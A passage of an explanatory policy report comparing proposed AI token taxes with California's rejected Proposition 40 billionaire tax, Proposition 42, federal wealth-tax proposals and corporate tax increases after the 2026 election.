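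Andrew Lautz and Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, who had criticized Wyden's plan before the election, reached a similar conclusion about taxes generally. In a November report quoted by Rosenberg and Rainey, they wrote that Democrats would have "limited maneuvering room in 2027" because of Trump's veto. They expected Democratic tax bills to serve as "messaging and discussion vehicles" that would shape later policy. Such discussion could be quite useful for an AI tax, because its sponsors have two years to settle details such as how to treat resold services and downloadable models before a president who might sign the bill could take office in January 2029.

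### California's Proposition 40

The best-known tax vote of the election, on California's Proposition 40, did not directly concern AI. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% of net worth on each of the state's billionaires. Voters rejected it by 52.9% to 47.1%, a margin of about 630,000 votes, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Those figures come from the count on 9 November, when the Associated Press called the result, and officials had not yet certified them.

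The tax would have applied to anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Payment would have been due in 2027, though taxpayers could have spread it over five years at a higher total cost. Real estate, pensions and retirement accounts would mostly have been exempt, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Proposition 40*. The state would have spent 90% of the money on health care and the rest on education, food assistance and administering the tax.

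Much of the argument was about whether billionaires would leave California. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure out of concern that they would, while Sanders and Ro Khanna campaigned for it. The health care workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise about $100 billion. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to raise tens of billions, but also expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax from billionaires who moved away. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, estimated one-time revenue of about $30 billion and calculated that California would eventually lose more than it gained.

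A token tax wouldn't depend on where anyone lives. Proposition 40 applied to individuals, married couples and trusts, as the California Budget & Policy Center explained, and it counted their wealth worldwide. A founder with $10 billion of shares in an AI company would have owed $500 million once under Proposition 40, or nothing after moving to Texas in time. If the company had $10 billion in AI revenue, Casar's tax would cost it $300 million every year, wherever the founder lived.

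Proposition 40 also had a different purpose from an AI tax. Someone who wanted AI companies to pay for retraining had no reason to see a tax for hospitals as a substitute, and someone who opposed AI taxes might have voted for Proposition 40 to protect health care. Californians approved a tax on high incomes on the same ballot, one of five tax questions they faced, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), so they didn't reject taxes on the rich altogether.

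Anyone planning to put an AI tax to voters, as Tom Steyer had promised to do, can learn more from the campaign than from the result. In an October poll by the University of California, Berkeley, 45% of registered voters were in favor, 43% were against and 12% were undecided. In the final vote, the share in favor was only about two points higher, while the share against was about ten points higher. This suggests that late deciders mostly voted no, though the comparison isn't exact because not all registered voters cast a ballot.

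Opponents had plenty of money to persuade voters. Their main committee raised more than $333 million, about ten times what supporters raised and over four times what all the AI super PACs had spent on congressional races nationwide. The Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. A state token tax would threaten some of the same companies' revenue, so the majorities that supported AI taxes in summer polls might shrink too.

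The opponents also backed Proposition 42, a constitutional amendment that would stop the state from introducing taxes on financial assets and from making most taxes retroactive. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported on 5 November that it had passed. On 9 November the measure led by 51.7% to 48.3%, but the Associated Press had still not called the result.

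If the lead held, Proposition 42 probably wouldn't prevent a state token tax, because such a tax would apply to sales or use rather than to assets people own. The measure would block a second attempt at a wealth tax unless voters amended the constitution again. The union behind Proposition 40 had already said it might return to the ballot in 2028 (Backus, 2026, *California Prop 40 results*).

### Wealth taxes after the election

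The defeat in California didn't discourage Democrats in Washington from proposing similar federal taxes. Khanna and Sanders propose an annual 5% federal tax on billionaires' wealth. Maryland senator Chris Van Hollen, who proposes a higher income tax, told Politico there seemed to be "growing support" for taxing wealth. Newsom, who opposed the state measure, has called for a federal minimum tax on people worth at least $100 million. A federal tax removes his main objection, because billionaires can't escape it by moving from California to Florida.

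Khanna co-sponsored Casar's token tax, and Sanders introduced the bill to transfer half the shares of AI companies, so neither seems to treat a wealth tax as a replacement for taxing AI. But the Khanna-Sanders wealth tax would achieve part of what Sanders wants from the share transfer. Much of the wealth created by AI belongs to founders and early investors, and a wealth tax would collect some of it even while their companies make no profit. Unlike a corporate tax, a token tax could also raise money from unprofitable companies, but they may pass it on to customers, which is much harder to do with a tax on an owner's fortune.

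Under a wealth tax, someone with $10 billion from supermarkets would owe as much as someone with $10 billion from chips. The tax would not change an employer's choice between a worker and an AI service, because the price of the service would stay the same. It would therefore not slow layoffs, one of Casar's main aims, but it also would not discourage useful work with AI.

A wealth tax on billionaires would face a legal problem that a token tax wouldn't. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on billionaires, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a wealth tax is direct. A token tax is an excise tax, which has to be uniform across the country but doesn't have to be divided among the states. Officials would also have to value shares in private companies each year to collect a wealth tax, whereas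 Casar's tax is based mostly on revenue that companies already record.

Van Hollen's plan would raise the top income tax rate from 37% to 49% and the top rate on capital gains from 23.8% to 35.8%. A founder who sold shares at a $100 million profit would owe up to $12 million more, but one who kept the shares would owe nothing extra. Van Hollen would use the money to cut taxes for people with lower incomes. Watson and York's *Details and Analysis of the Van Hollen and Booker Tax Cut Plans*, from the Tax Foundation, estimates that his plan would cost the government $86 billion over ten years. The plan therefore wouldn't pay for the retraining or public jobs that supporters of AI taxes want.

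Democrats could pay for them with more conventional tax increases. Geraghty quotes a Wall Street Journal list that begins with House Democrats' 2021 plan to raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 26.5%. Democrats could also reverse parts of the 2025 tax law, including its larger incentives for business investment. Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania, who is in line to chair the House Budget Committee, told the Journal that there was "a lot of potential revenue" in undoing tax cuts for the rich. His committee would draft the House's budget resolution, the first step towards a reconciliation bill.

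A higher corporate tax rate would reach many of the employers that gain from AI. The employer that replaced a $60,000 worker with a $20,000 AI service had $44,590 more profit. At 26.5% instead of 21%, it would owe about $2,450 more on that profit, roughly four times the $600 that a 3% tax would add to the price of the service. But it would owe the same extra tax if the profit had nothing to do with AI and came, for example, from hiring good salespeople. Ending the investment incentives would cost data center operators a great deal, and it would also cost factories and farms that buy new machinery.

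In the first two weeks after the election, Democrats talked more about taxing rich people and corporations in general than about taxing AI. Such taxes could spread AI's wealth in place of an AI tax, and some could pay for help for displaced workers, but none would rise automatically with AI use or unemployment as Casar's does. The party had not yet made a choice. Howard Gleckman of the Tax Policy Center expected Democrats to try to raise taxes on "certain businesses and high-income households", but thought it was "much too soon to know how".
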